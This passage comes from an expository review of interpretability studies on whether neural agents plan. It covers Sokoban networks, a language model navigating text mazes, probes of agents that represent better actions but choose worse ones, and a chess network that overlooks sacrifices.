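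The study's most useful result is its account of how the plan forms. Connections between the channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections that make routes compete, in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level. They predicted these effects from their account, which makes it more credible than a description fitted afterwards. They also found the same main components in four other networks trained from different seeds.

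Both networks had learned by a model-free method, yet they looked ahead. The choices Wang's network made in the two-step task could not show that it did so.

### A language model in a maze

The previous section described the useless keys in an evaluation of goal-directedness. That evaluation also examined the internal workings of its agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent saw a whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. The agent made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes. Averaged across densities, its moves were optimal 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest.

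The researchers then reflected the mazes, rotated them, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal, none of which made the mazes harder. Across 300 pairs of mazes for each change, they found no significant difference in performance. This counts against the agent preferring one direction or relying on a memorized layout, though a small preference could have gone undetected.

The agent did less well in mazes with useless keys. It picked up a key in 17% of these runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

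To see what the agent represented, the researchers trained probes to classify each square of the maze from the model's activity just before it began to reason. In 11-by-11 mazes, a small neural network classified about 76% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The neural network often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal or the agent, but its best guess for each was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest mazes. After the model had reasoned, the neural network's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

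Other probes predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best of them got the next move right 42% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66% using activity from afterwards. It got the first five moves all right only 7% of the time using the activity from before reasoning. Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and all five right about 0.1% of the time. But chance is easy to beat, because a route through a maze often continues in the same direction, and a probe can learn this without finding a plan.

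The researchers also checked the moves that were wrong in the real maze against the map that the probe had recovered, and on average 58% of them were right on that map. Some mistakes may therefore come from a poor map rather than from lack of a goal. Overall, though, the agent's moves fitted the real maze better (87%) than the recovered map (83%), so the probe had probably missed some of what the agent was using.

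To intervene on the model, the researchers took activity from a version of the maze in which the agent or the goal had moved, and patched it into a run on the original. Patching one layer at a time did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did, but replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is close to showing it a different maze. The information may be spread across layers, as the researchers suggest. These results show that the model had a rough map and some information about its coming moves, but not which part of either its action depended on.

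### The better action is represented and the worse one chosen

An agent can hold the right information and still act badly. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models, GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, that tended to alternate between the same actions. In one task, the agent crossed a 5-by-5 grid, seeing only neighbouring squares but keeping a record of those it had seen. Depending on the model, 33% to 81% of attempts included a loop of two alternating actions. In the other task, the agent shopped on a simulated website and earned more reward the better its purchase matched its instructions.

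The researchers trained linear probes to rank the available actions by value. In the grid, an action's value depended on how many steps would remain to the goal after taking it, given what the agent had seen so far. On the website, they estimated the value of clicking a product by letting the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging its reward. The table shows how often the agent chose the worse action, and how often the probe picked the better one in those situations.

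| Task and model | Agent chose the worse action | Probe was right when the agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 99% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 38% | 99% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 36% | 96% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 86% |
| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 89% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 79% |

Some of this success could come from computation in the probe rather than in the network. Another probe recovered the observed grid almost perfectly, so the value probe may be able to use that information to calculate which move is better. In the grid, Luo and colleagues compared their value probe with a rule that always prefers the square closest to the goal, ignoring walls. The probe also did well where walls forced a detour and that rule failed. A stricter comparison would use a probe trained on the grid itself, like the probes trained only on the Sokoban board.

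Pushing the activity in the direction that the probe reads as higher value had little consistent effect on the agent's choices. The researchers then tried another direction, based on how activity changes when values really differ. For example, they showed the model the same grid twice, with one square blocked in one version and free in the other. From many such pairs, they fitted a rule of the form

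change in activity ≈ *B* × change in value,

where *B* is a table of weights. Adding the activity that this rule predicts for a higher value shifted the agent towards the better action more reliably, especially in later layers. Random changes of the same size did not reproduce the pattern. A direction that is good for reading a value is therefore not necessarily one that controls the action.

Luo and colleagues then used the probe to select the preferred action at each step and the fitted rule to push the agent towards it. In the grid, success rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. Each figure comes from 100 mazes, so GPT-OSS-20B gained only six successes. The controller replaced moves into known walls with the best valid move, which may account for part of the gains if the ordinary runs had no such help.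 All three models also scored higher in the shopping task, with the largest increase from 0.36 to 0.45 out of 1.

The gap between the value and the choice matters most to a tester who wants to know why an agent acts. The agent seems to have the knowledge of consequences that goal-directed action requires, but that knowledge does not seem to govern what it does. A tester who used only the probe might have classed a looping agent as goal-directed. The agents that kept using a search tool they had judged useless showed a similar gap, though the evidence there came from asking them. Here too, the cause may not be habit. The proposed test of silencing a cue-to-response pathway could check whether it is.

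Leela's chess network has the same problem. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final step to the activity in earlier layers to see which move each layer would have produced. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer produced the winning move but the final layer did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was also working in these puzzles, and the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the correct move higher in 97% of them.

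Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they changed the activity in a late layer to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles. Like the default policy in Moskovitz's agent, this preference suits most situations but also prevails in some where looking ahead would lead to a different choice.

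### When an intervention misleads

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change to the chess network let it solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. Erasing part of a network can also reduce its success for reasons unrelated to planning, much as an injured animal may stop pressing a lever because it can't move its paw. A fall in performance is therefore weaker evidence than a specific new action that the tester predicted, such as taking the long way round. Random changes of equal size help to measure the general damage, and testers should also check tasks that ought to be unaffected.

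Even if an intervention has no effect, the agent may still depend on the information it targeted. The network may hold a copy elsewhere, or the tester may have changed the wrong layer. A tester who changed only one layer of GPT-OSS-20B would have concluded that the agent's choice of move did not depend on the position of the goal. An intervention can also be so strong that it puts the network into a state that no real situation would produce. The network's behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally chooses.

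### A plan without the reason it works

Even a plan that guides the agent may not represent why the means works. The connections in the Sokoban network represent where a box goes when the agent pushes it, and that it cannot go through a wall. This is enough to plan long routes, but it is only part of a model of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network does not represent the length of a route in its plan channels, although the agent loses reward with every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route reaches the box first as the plan spreads. When they interfered with this process, the agent took the longer route.

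Bush and colleagues also tested their network on levels in which walls appeared or disappeared, and its plans adapted. This shows that the plans take obstacles into account, but a push still moved a box in the usual way in every level. To find out whether a network represents what makes a push or a pull work, the tester has to change that mechanism and then read the plan.

In the cloth task, the tester could train one probe to detect whether the agent is about to pull and another to detect whether it expects the toy to arrive. The tester would then put the toy beside the cloth. If the agent pulled and the second probe showed that it still expected the toy to arrive, it would be planning from a false belief about what pulling does. If it pulled while expecting the toy to stay where it was, the pull would look more like a habit. If it left the cloth alone, the tester could change the network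 activity that represents the toy as resting on the cloth and see whether the agent began to pull.
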